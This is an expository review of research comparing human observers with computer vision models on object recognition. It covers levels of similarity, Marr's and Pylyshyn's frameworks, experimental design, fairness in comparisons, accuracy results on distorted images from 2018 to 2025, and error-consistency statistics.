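# Comparing vision models with human observers: behavioural tests and what they show about internal similarity

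## What is being compared, and what a match could mean

To compare human and machine vision, researchers give people and computer vision models the same images and the same task, usually naming the object in the picture, and score how far their answers agree. Interest in such tests grew after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the year before. Networks have improved greatly since then, which has led to the suggestion that they recognise objects in something like the way people do.

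In a single trial, a person might see a photograph of a cat for a fifth of a second, blurred to little more than a soft grey shape, and pick "cat" from a list of sixteen categories. A network given the same image also ranks "cat" highest. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, ran 85,120 similar trials with 90 people, using blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images, and tested 52 models on the same images. One matching trial means very little, since a blind guess among sixteen categories is right about 6% of the time. Even if neither was guessing, they may have used different features, such as the ears and the line of the back for the person, and the tone of the fur or the carpet underneath for the network.

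With thousands of trials a match starts to mean something, but people take it to mean at least five different things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model and people give the same answers on the images in the test.
2. They would also give the same answers on new kinds of image, say snow instead of blur, or drawings instead of photographs.
3. They rely on the same cues, for instance the cat's outline and not its fur.
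4. They form similar representations, so that inside both of them a cat is close to a dog and far from a car.
5. They perform the same computation on the way from image to answer.

Claims 1 and 2 are about behavioural agreement, which concerns only the systems' answers, however they are produced. Claims 3 to 5 are about internal similarity, which concerns what happens between the image and the answer. The claims run from least to most ambitious, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, two systems could represent the cat identically and still label it differently, or both could rely on outlines but disagree about which outlines are cats.

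Even claim 1 can be tested coarsely, by comparing accuracy, or more finely, by comparing errors on individual images. Two observers who each get 80% of the images right may miss quite different ones. Researchers therefore also compute error consistency, which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

Inferring claim 2 from claim 1 has failed in a well-known case. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews an experiment in which networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but improved little or not at all on others. Training on a mixture of distortions, including low contrast, rotation and salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white pixels), did not help the networks with uniform noise. People were still 50–60%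 correct at a level of uniform noise that reduced networks not trained on distortions to guessing. These accuracy results are now out of date. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported models that were more accurate than people on most of their altered images. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic distortions that are probably absent from current models' training data, the best models matched or outperformed people. But the accurate models from 2021 still made errors on different images than people did.

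"New" here usually means new to the model, which is hard to judge when a model has trained on a large part of the web. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) instead ranks distortions by how much they change human accuracy from its level on clean images. Of its 65 distortion settings, 58 changed human accuracy significantly.

Ordinary photographs are poor evidence of which cues a model or a person uses, because the cues occur together. A cat's outline, for example, nearly always comes with a cat's fur. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* makes the general point that real-world images contain many unknown correlations between features, so a surprisingly simple feature could explain an impressive match.

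### The systems under test

A convolutional network, such as AlexNet, slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern like an edge, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches starting in the first layer. The standard versions of both are trained on labelled photographs (typically ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories) and output a score for each category.

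The other names describe how a model is trained or how it gives its answer, so they can apply to models of either of the first two kinds. An image-text model such as CLIP learns to match images with captions. To classify the blurred cat, a researcher supplies captions like "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a chair" and takes the one that the model matches most closely to the image. The part of CLIP that processes the image can be a convolutional network or a transformer. A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. A researcher can give it the same question that a human participant gets, but its answer may then depend on the wording as well as the image.

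A generative classifier turns the usual problem round. Most classifiers estimate the probability of each label given the image. A generative one asks, for each label, how probable this exact image would be if the label were true. By Bayes' rule

p(label | image) ∝ p(image | label) × p(label),

so if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the winner is the label under which the image is most probable. An image generator that works from text can do this job, at some computational cost.

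Because the categories overlap, a difference between two models rarely has one obvious cause. Geirhos and colleagues varied the architecture, the training objective and the amount of data, and found that more data had the largest effect on accuracy with altered images.

Psychophysics measures how people's responses depend on stimuli that the experimenter controls. For example, an experimenter might show people many images of animals and objects at several levels of blur and plot the share of correct answers at each level. To match people, a model must reproduce the whole curve and the particular mistakes people make at each level of blur.

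### Representations and how to compare them

When a network processes an image, the pattern of activity across the units at one stage is that stage's representation of the image. In a brain, the pattern is across neurons, or across voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures.

"Representation" also has an older, stricter sense. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) defined it as a formal system for making certain information explicit, and used numerals as his example. Decimal 37 and binary 100101 are the same number, but powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary. Researchers routinely call an activity pattern a representation before anyone has worked out what information, if any, it makes explicit.

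Comparing patterns directly runs into trouble, since the fifth unit of a network corresponds to nothing in particular in a brain. The way round this is to compare relations between images. Suppose a stage has three units, and that a cat produces the activities (3, 4, 0), a dog (4, 3, 0) and a car (0, 3, 4). One common measure of likeness is the cosine: multiply two patterns unit by unit, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two patterns, which are 5 in every case here. For the cat and the dog that gives (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96. Doing the same for every pair produces the representational similarity matrix:

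| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| dog | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 |
| car | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |

A second system might have four units, in which the cat produces (9, 12, 20, 0), the dog (12, 16, 15, 0) and the car (0, 0, 15, 20). Its matrix is identical to the first system's, even though it has a different number of units and far larger activities. The method is attractive because researchers don't have to work out which unit corresponds to which neuron, as *Representational geometry* explains. Real matrices cover many more images and never coincide exactly, so researchers correlate the entries of one with the entries of the other. Many papers tabulate dissimilarity instead, with zeros down the diagonal, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* does. Researchers also have to choose a measure (*THINGSvision*, a software package for this work, offers four),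 and two systems that match closely under one measure may not match closely under another.

The second common method is linear prediction. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's unit activities to the brain's responses to some images, then correlate its predictions with the brain's responses to images left out of the fit. *DNNBrain* does this for AlexNet and a region of higher visual cortex. A high score means that the network contains the information needed to predict the brain's responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that quite diverse vision models got comparable scores on both methods, so neither currently distinguishes well between models.

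### Levels of analysis and kinds of equivalence

Much of this literature takes its vocabulary from Marr, who held that a full understanding of any information-processing device has three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't matter). The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for example with decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The third level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware, so even claim 5 does not require a network to be built like a brain.

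The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, draws a related line between two kinds of theory. A theory is weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, has an example, taken from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, that needs nothing but arithmetic. A machine receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1 to 5. Apparently it copies its input. Then it receives 6 and returns 126. A formula that fits is

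(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

since the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The copying theory was right on every tested input and wrong on the next one, which is how claim 1 can hold while claim 2 fails.

Suppose the machine's last step is actually to add (2n − n) instead of n. The outputs are the same for every number, so no list of answers could distinguish the two programs, and the program is called "not identifiable" from its answers. The two programs are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent because Buller's definition of strong equivalence requires each intermediate state of one program to have exactly one counterpart in the other, with the same transitions between them.

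Marr thought psychophysics bore fairly directly on algorithm and representation, because different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Psychophysical evidence was the main reason he and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded that their first algorithm for getting depth from the two eyes' images was not the brain's. He also cites an experiment on judging how surfaces tilt, in which people's errors stayed the same size over a wide range of orientations. This suggested that the visual system encodes the angles themselves and not, for example, their cosines. Two recent papers use a handy scheme that gives behaviour a narrower role. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) assigns behavioural tests to Marr's top level, the computational one, and comparisons of representations to the algorithmic level. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues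 (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, map weak equivalence and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence onto the same two levels.

Pylyshyn adds response times. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, people memorised a short list and then judged whether a probe item had been on it. Their times rose steadily with the length of the list, and just as steeply when the item was present as when it was absent. If people stopped searching on finding the item, the "absent" times should have risen about twice as steeply, so they seem to have searched the whole list every time. The accuracy of the answers would never have revealed that. (The trick carries over badly to most image classifiers, which run through the same number of steps for every image.)

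Behaviour can be strong evidence against a proposed algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence for one, because another algorithm that nobody has thought of might fail in the same cases.

Richardson and colleagues object that Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for any comparison of brains with computers. It requires both to run the same algorithm on the same basic operations, which they consider neither attainable nor desirable for AI. They rename this standard "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser match on seven features of the problem-solving process, such as trial and revision, so the term now has two meanings in the literature. Their features suit extended work, such as a mathematician's, better than a glance lasting a fifth of a second. But their objection also applies to vision, because whether two systems perform "the same computation" depends on how finely one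 describes the steps, and a claim that doesn't specify the level of detail is hard to test.

### What vision science and engineering want from a match

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish two kinds of model of human vision. A statistical model has to predict people's responses, which requires only claims 1 and 2. A mechanistic model has to explain those responses through parts whose causal role a scientist can follow, which requires something like claims 3 to 5. They judged that networks in 2023 were at best statistical models, and "promising—but not yet adequate" ones for rapid object recognition. They also allow that the brain may be too complicated for any model to be both accurate and easy to understand.

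An engineer who doesn't care whether a network resembles a brain may still need to know where it will fail. People tend to judge by eye how hard a scene is, so a driver has some warning if a driver-assistance system struggles in the same fog. Wichmann and Geirhos describe tests that gave no such warning, in which researchers searched for viewpoints that would defeat standard networks of an older generation. The networks' accuracy mostly fell below 20%, from 70–80% on ordinary photographs, while people recognised the same objects without effort. Internal similarity matters to the engineer mainly as a reason to extrapolate, because a model that uses the same cues as people can be trusted more on images that nobody has tested.

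The engineer also has to distinguish human-likeness from skill. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scored vision models' answers on silhouettes against both the correct answer and the answer most people gave, and the two scores diverged. The models in *LAION-C* were typically more accurate than people on distortions involving occlusion or changes in brightness, which means they were right on some images that people got wrong.

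## Giving people and models the same recognition test

Most accuracy figures in this field come from one experimental design or a close copy of it. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues used it in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) to collect 82,880 trials in a Tübingen laboratory. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues used it again with new participants and many more models.

### One trial, step by step

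The participant sits in a dark room, a little over a metre from a calibrated monitor. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds:

1. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 ms, so that the participant is looking at the right spot.
2. The image appears for 200 ms.
3. A patch of random noise, called the mask, replaces it for 200 ms.
4. Icons for sixteen categories stay on the screen for 1,500 ms, and the participant clicks on one, guessing if necessary.

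Participants can change their answer, and only the last click counts. A trial without a click counts as an error. In 2018, about 2% of trials had no click. A session of 1,280 trials takes 47 minutes, plus breaks.

The categories are five kinds of animal (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five kinds of vehicle (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They are broad to match how people usually name things. ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred breeds of dog, but most people who see a German shepherd will say "dog". A fixed list gives people and models the same chance of guessing right, and it prevents a cautious participant from answering "don't know" to an image that the network has to label.

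The timing is the most debatable choice. Standard image classifiers are feedforward, so activity passes only once from the first layer to the last. The brain has feedback connections throughout, so a person with enough time can reprocess an image in ways that such a network can't. People can recognise an ordinary photograph from a single glance of less than 200 ms, so the brief exposure is long enough for recognition. The mask then gives the visual system something else to process. (The mask is "1/f" noise, in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, roughly as in natural photographs.) Geirhos and colleagues claim only that this procedure reduces the influence of feedback as far as an experiment of this kind can. We can't tell from people's answers how much feedback remains.

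In the 2021 experiment, the image was about 5.6 cm across and viewed from 107 cm, so it covered three degrees of visual angle. At that size it fell on or near the fovea, the small central part of the retina where vision is sharpest. A larger image would have put people at a disadvantage, because they would have seen its outer parts less sharply, while a network receives every part at the same resolution.

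Both studies tested a few people for a long time each, rather than many people briefly online. In the laboratory, the researchers could control timing to the millisecond, check everyone's eyesight and make sure nobody was doing something else. This control matters most for images near the limit of visibility, because an image at 5% contrast might be anything from faint to invisible on an uncalibrated laptop screen.

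The 2021 study used 17 datasets. Twelve came from the 2018 study: greyscale, false colours, low contrast, blur (which removes fine detail), high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), uniform noise, rotation, two manipulations of the image's spatial frequencies, and three versions of a warping effect called an eidolon. Four people completed each of these. The other five datasets were sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, with five to ten people per dataset. In total, the study had 90 observers and 85,120 trials.

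In the 2018 study, each participant saw a different random selection of images. This works for measuring accuracy, but it can't show whether two people fail on the same images. The 2021 study also fixed this limitation, by showing several people the same images. Researchers have to decide whether participants will see the same images before collecting data, because no later analysis can make up for a lack of overlap.

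The 2018 experiments also had some smaller problems that are easy to repeat. In the first half of the experiments, people saw images of 256 × 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 × 224. The researchers had also saved those images as JPEG files, and JPEG compression does some damage to the image. When low-contrast images were saved in an uncompressed format instead, the networks did better on average, and so did three people who retook the test, by 2.7 percentage points.

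### Turning a model's output into one of sixteen answers

A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability to each of 1,000 labels, 227 of which belong to one of the sixteen categories. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ignored the other labels, added up the probabilities within each category and chose the category with the largest total. In 2021, they averaged the probabilities within each category instead.

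Averaging the label probabilities within each category, instead of adding them up, avoids favouring categories with more labels. Suppose "dog" covers 100 labels and "knife" only one, and a network gives a probability of 0.004 to each breed of dog and 0.3 to the knife. Adding gives 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for knife, so the answer is "dog", even though no single breed was likely. Averaging gives 0.004 for dog and 0.3 for knife, so the answer is "knife".

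Averaging also follows from Bayes' rule. During training all labels were about equally common, so a category with 100 labels was 100 times as common as a category with one. In the test all sixteen categories are equally common. Correcting for that means dividing each category's total by its number of labels n:

p(category | image) ∝ (1/n) × (sum of the probabilities of its n labels).

This correction is so strong that if the same network gave 0.9 to "beagle", nothing to the other breeds and 0.02 to the knife, it would still answer "knife", by 0.02 to 0.009. That answer is right only if the network's small probabilities are reliable, and in many networks they aren't. The main alternative is to retrain the last layer of each network to output the sixteen categories directly. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this because retraining involves many choices that could bias the result. In ShuffleNet,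 a small network, the last layer holds more than half of all the parameters.

Researchers have to constrain how multimodal models word their answers. *LAION-C* told GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as an image-recognition service, listed sixteen categories with examples of each ("a cat, like e.g. domestic cat, lion, cheetah"), and required a one-word reply even when the model was unsure. Without the examples, a model might reasonably not classify a lion as a cat.

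Some replies will break the rules anyway. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) offered models two labels per image and counted any other reply as wrong, but they left out the few images on which Gemini returned a safety error instead of an answer. Geirhos and colleagues counted a person's missing click as wrong. Either policy is defensible, but a study that counts people's missing answers as wrong and leaves out models' missing answers gives the models a small advantage.

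### When a difference in answers is only a difference in circumstances

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives a useful account of what makes such a test fair. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. People who know English well still lose track of a long enough sentence because they run out of working memory. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity and to drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

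Firestone argues that researchers routinely make this allowance for babies and chimpanzees but almost never for machines. He proposes three remedies and gives a case for each where it changed how researchers interpreted a result.

One way to make the test more equal is to give the machine a human limitation. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person receives only what gets through a screen and an eye. This may explain why tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog, which some researchers took as proof of a profound difference in processing. Some of the changes are too small for an ordinary monitor to display. In an experiment that Firestone describes, researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks and then looked for changes that still fooled the networks. The changes they found also made the cat look more like a dog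 to people, and people who saw the image briefly tended to call it a dog.

Another way to match the tests is to limit people to the answers a machine can give. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same pattern as some black and white bars on a swirling background, but the network can only output one of its fixed labels. When Firestone and Zhou made people choose from those labels, people picked the same one as the network more often than chance would predict.

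The third remedy is to give people and machines different stimuli when that is needed to make the task the same. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When a second group of researchers chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply. The gradual decline therefore doesn't show that only people rely on indivisible features.

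On a less generous reading, the crossword result shows that people can work out which label best fits a pattern, but it may show little about what they see without a list of labels. Forced choice can therefore create agreement as well as reveal it. With the sixteen icons, too, a person who thinks "some sort of animal" and a network that scores "bear" slightly above the other options can give the same answer.

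The Tübingen design mostly uses Firestone's second kind of limit, since people get a fixed list and a short look, like the network. It does little to give networks human limits. For example, people struggle to see an image at 3% contrast, but the file still contains the differences between pixels, and a network can in principle amplify them. If a model beats people on such images, part of its lead may come from not sharing the eye's limited sensitivity to contrast.

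Fairness also applies to the human side of the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other systems against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Critics of neural networks have examined the networks' scores carefully but have paid far less attention to how the human equivalent was chosen and scored. Collecting real human answers under stated conditions partly corrects this by replacing assumptions about what any person could see with measured scores, which are often low on heavily distorted images.

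Fair tests sometimes confirm a difference between people and machines. This is Firestone's answer to the objection that, with enough ingenuity, one can always find some constraint that excuses a machine's failure. For example, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another or touching it, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Poor human eyesight could not explain this difference, because people did better than the networks. The response format could not explain it either, since both had the same two options. The result applies to those networks and not to later designs, but identifying the constraints that might matter and ruling them out one at a time is the right way to argue for a difference.

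### What extra viewing time does

Nearly all the datasets so far change the surface of an image (its colours, contrast or fine detail) and leave the object in its usual position. Ollikka and colleagues instead changed the position, showing 3D models of 51 kinds of object either upright or rotated to an odd angle. The background was empty, so nobody could guess the object from its surroundings.

Twenty-four people took part. Half of them saw each image for 40 ms and the other half for 150 ms, followed in both cases by a mask, after which they chose between two names. Everyone then did the same images again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average. All but one of the five image-only networks were perfect on the upright objects, and the remaining one made a single mistake. The rotated objects produced these scores:

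| Observer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 69.8% |
| Best image-only network | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |

With only two options, a blind guess is right half the time, so these percentages overstate how often people and networks recognised the object. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the object, those who had 40 ms recognised about 40% of the objects, and those who had 150 ms about 77%. The same calculation gives 40% for the best network.

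Whether people recognise objects at odd angles better than networks do depends on how long they get to look. An experimenter who tested people only at 40 ms would have reported a tie. That comparison would have been fair because the network gets only one pass through the image, but misleading because people ordinarily get to look for longer. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need extra processing time to recognise an object at an odd angle. They also found that even with very little time, people made different mistakes from the networks, so the tie in accuracy didn't mean that people under time pressure work like a feedforward network.

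Experiments from the 1980s, cited in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), support the same conclusion. The time people needed to recognise an everyday object rose linearly with its angle from upright, whereas a feedforward network takes the same time at every angle.

The design has two weaknesses. First, in the condition without a time limit, the two names were on the screen from the start, whereas in the brief conditions they appeared only after the image had gone. People with unlimited time could therefore check the picture against each name, which may explain some of their advantage. The comparison between 40 and 150 ms doesn't have this problem. Second, the researchers used a network called EfficientNet to help pick the images, and included many rotated views because EfficientNet got them wrong. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison,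 but other networks may get the same images wrong. On the rotated views that EfficientNet got right, the best image-only network reached 82% and people nearly 100%, so biased selection explains only part of the gap.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception. The other multimodal models in the study, versions of GPT-4 and Claude, lost accuracy on rotated objects much as the image-only networks did, so being multimodal was not enough to prevent the drop. Gemini also had to reply in one or two words, so a model can apparently match the accuracy people reach with their extra two seconds without any written reasoning.

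### Accuracy from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three well-known convolutional networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and false colours. People did slightly better on low contrast and the two frequency manipulations, and much better on the rest, which were uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolons.

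As images got worse, people's guesses stayed spread over all sixteen categories, while the networks' guesses narrowed to a few. In heavy noise, ResNet-152 classified almost everything as a bottle. Training on distorted images helped little with new distortions. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise got only 11–14% right on that kind, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

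By 2021 much of the gap had closed, mainly because of larger training sets. The accuracies below are averages over all 17 datasets in the second study, leaving out the undistorted images and any condition in which people averaged less than 20%:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
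| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

ViT-L did slightly better than the average person, and Noisy Student did much better. The best models outperformed people on 12 of the 17 datasets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blur and cue-conflict images, most of which keep an object's overall shape but remove or replace its surface detail.

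Extra training data also had a clear effect when Geirhos and colleagues ran a regression over all their models (p < 0.00001). Being a transformer had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.86), although transformers and convolutional networks benefited from extra data to different degrees. Learning without labels made little difference. Networks trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool them became worse at coping with ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees roughly halved their accuracy.

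The study also measured how far each model's accuracy was from people's by averaging the squared difference across all conditions. CLIP came closest, at 0.023, a typical gap of about 15 percentage points. Noisy Student scored 0.040, a typical gap of 20 points, and much of that gap arose because it was more accurate than people.

The 2021 results left open whether the models with the most training data were coping with something new or had already seen blurred and grainy pictures on the web. The researchers behind *LAION-C* showed that the worry was justified for a popular benchmark of noise, blur and weather effects, by finding similar pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images. They then designed six much more artificial distortions:

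- mosaic: small tiles, each replaced by another photograph of similar colour
- glitched: displaced strips and shifted colours, like a broken video signal
- vertical lines: the picture redrawn in short, bent strokes
- geometric shapes: hundreds of overlapping circles, squares and stars
- stickers: up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs pasted on top
- luminance checkerboard: a grid of alternately brightened and darkened squares

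LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION collection on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, while the older benchmark is about 40 from it. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar to the models than the older benchmark, but not that it is entirely new to them.

Nineteen people each classified 600 of these images, choosing from sixteen categories, most of them different from the earlier ones. They could look for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier studies. These are the percentages correct, averaged over five levels of intensity:

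| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six, compared with 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o got 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both slightly ahead of the average person. (Both date from 2024, and newer models have replaced them.)

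Each participant saw 300 images with one distortion and 300 with another, so the scores in the "best person" column come from different people. So does the overall figure of 55.2% that *LAION-C* gives for the best human observer. With 300 images, a score near 55% has a standard error of about three points, so the best people and the best models are nearly tied in the top three rows of the table, but far apart in the bottom three.

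The models do outperform people there, but this may not be because they are better at recognising objects. At the highest intensity, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. The researchers suspect that models use the background that is still visible, such as a bit of water around a boat that is almost entirely covered. People could do this too, but they seem to do it less or less well. People had a long time to view the images, so time pressure alone cannot explain the models' lead.

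The three studies used different people, images and time limits, so their results from 2018 to 2025 are not directly comparable. Even so, machines clearly improved relative to people. In 2018, people recognised distorted objects better than ordinary networks did, but by 2025 there were several exceptions to the claim that people do better than machines.

### Setting the difficulty

Every result above depends on how strong the distortions were. A model will match people for reasons unrelated to vision if the distortions are so weak that both get everything right, or so strong that both are guessing. Ollikka and colleagues chose 40 and 150 ms from pilot experiments in which people scored between chance and perfect. *LAION-C* uses five levels per distortion, from one with nearly perfect accuracy to one at which either people or a standard vision transformer performed at chance.

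This still doesn't show how severe one distortion is compared with another, such as whether blur with a radius of five pixels is more severe than 10% contrast. Some benchmarks rank distortions by how much each one lowers a reference network's performance, but this builds that network's quirks into the scale. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, by Binxia Xu and colleagues, avoids this problem by ranking distortions by human accuracy. Its 65 distortion settings come from 14 of the 17 datasets of 2021.

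They first convert accuracy, a, to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 60% to 55% increases it by only an eighth. Both are falls of five percentage points, but in logits the first is 0.75 and the second 0.20, which better reflects the difference in errors.

They then compute Glass's Δ, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the normal spread:

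Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / (standard deviation without it).

For undistorted images the mean logit is 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% correct, and the standard deviation is 0.28. These come from 28 scores, four people in each of seven undistorted conditions. Now suppose that four people get 70%, 75%, 75% and 80% right at some level of noise. Their logits are 0.85, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.39, with a mean of 1.11. Then

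Δ = (1.11 − 2.14) / 0.28 ≈ −3.7,

so the noise has lowered accuracy by 3.7 times the usual spread between people. Pure guessing among sixteen categories has a logit of −2.71 and a Δ of about −17, so the useful part of the scale lies between 0 and −17.

Unlike similar measures, Glass's Δ divides by the spread on undistorted images. This suits the purpose here because people often differ more from each other on hard images. If the difference for each condition were divided by that condition's own spread, a hard condition on which people disagreed a lot would look easier than it is.

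Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model of overlapping clusters to the 65 values and those of the undistorted images, and found that four clusters fitted best. They call these reference (about as easy as clean photographs), near, far and extreme. People perform at chance in the extreme group, which Xu and colleagues recommend leaving out of any comparison. This is a more principled version of the 2021 rule of dropping conditions below 20%.

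People found sketches, and photographs turned on their side, hardly more difficult than clean photographs, though both are very different from the images an ImageNet network trained on. With four to seven people per condition, the test could have missed a small effect. A moderate blur, a moderate high-pass filter and a moderate eidolon look nothing like each other but are about equally hard on this scale. The kinds of mistake people make also depend more on the difficulty of a distortion than on its type.

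Which models score as more human-like depends on the difficulty of the test. Xu and colleagues tested 31 models and measured how much each one's errors agreed with people's, as a fraction of how much people's errors agreed with each other's. According to the abstract, convolutional networks agree with people better than transformers do at near difficulty and worse at far difficulty, but according to the introduction, the reverse is true.

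The results section supports the abstract, so the introduction evidently has convolutional networks and transformers swapped. At near difficulty, convolutional networks and image-text models both rank significantly above transformers (p < 0.01). At far difficulty, transformers and image-text models are about level, and both rank significantly above convolutional networks (p < 0.01). The detailed results also show the convolutional networks' agreement with people falling almost to zero on strong blur and strong uniform noise.

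Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet among their nine transformers, although it's a convolutional network. Misclassifying one model in nine is unlikely to reverse a result in both directions. A bigger problem is that the models, especially the image-text models, differ in training data as well as design, so the ranking doesn't show that design is responsible.

An average over all levels of distortion can favour either design, depending on the mix of mild and severe conditions in the test. A score for agreement with people is much easier to interpret when it is reported with human accuracy in the same conditions.

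## Measuring whether models and people fail on the same images

A model can match human accuracy at every level of blur and still fail on different images than people do. In 1963, David Green, who studied how people detect faint sounds, proposed a finer comparison that he called "molecular psychophysics". He thought a theory of perception should predict a person's response on each trial, not only an average over many trials or people. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. They note that Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models of perception once the models became advanced enough.

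Error consistency is a measure based on Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from 1960 that social scientists and medical researchers use to measure how far two raters agree. Two observers classify the same images, and the analysis keeps only whether each answer was right or wrong, not which category the observer chose.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two observers agree on an image, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate observers agree on most images whatever their errors look like. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one. So the first step is to work out how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which gives

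expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Error consistency is 1 if two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right and agree on 76:

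| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 68 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 12 | 8 |

The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The two observers both missed eight images, compared with the four expected by chance. If they had both missed seven, with the same accuracies, κ would have been 0.19, so a single image can change κ considerably in a small experiment.

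Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. Imagine that on some images the model simply copies the person's result, right or wrong, and that on the rest it is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the person. If it copies a quarter of the time, the two agree on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76% of the images, which is the example above. When the accuracies are equal, κ is exactly the probability of copying. (Nobody supposes that the model really copies. The point is that 0.25 is as much agreement as copying a quarter of the results would produce.)

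### What unequal accuracy does to the score

Now suppose the person is right on 80 of 100 images and the model on 95. Agreement is highest if the model's five errors all fall among the person's twenty. They still disagree on the other fifteen, so they agree on at most 85%. The expected agreement is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77, so κ can't exceed 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35.

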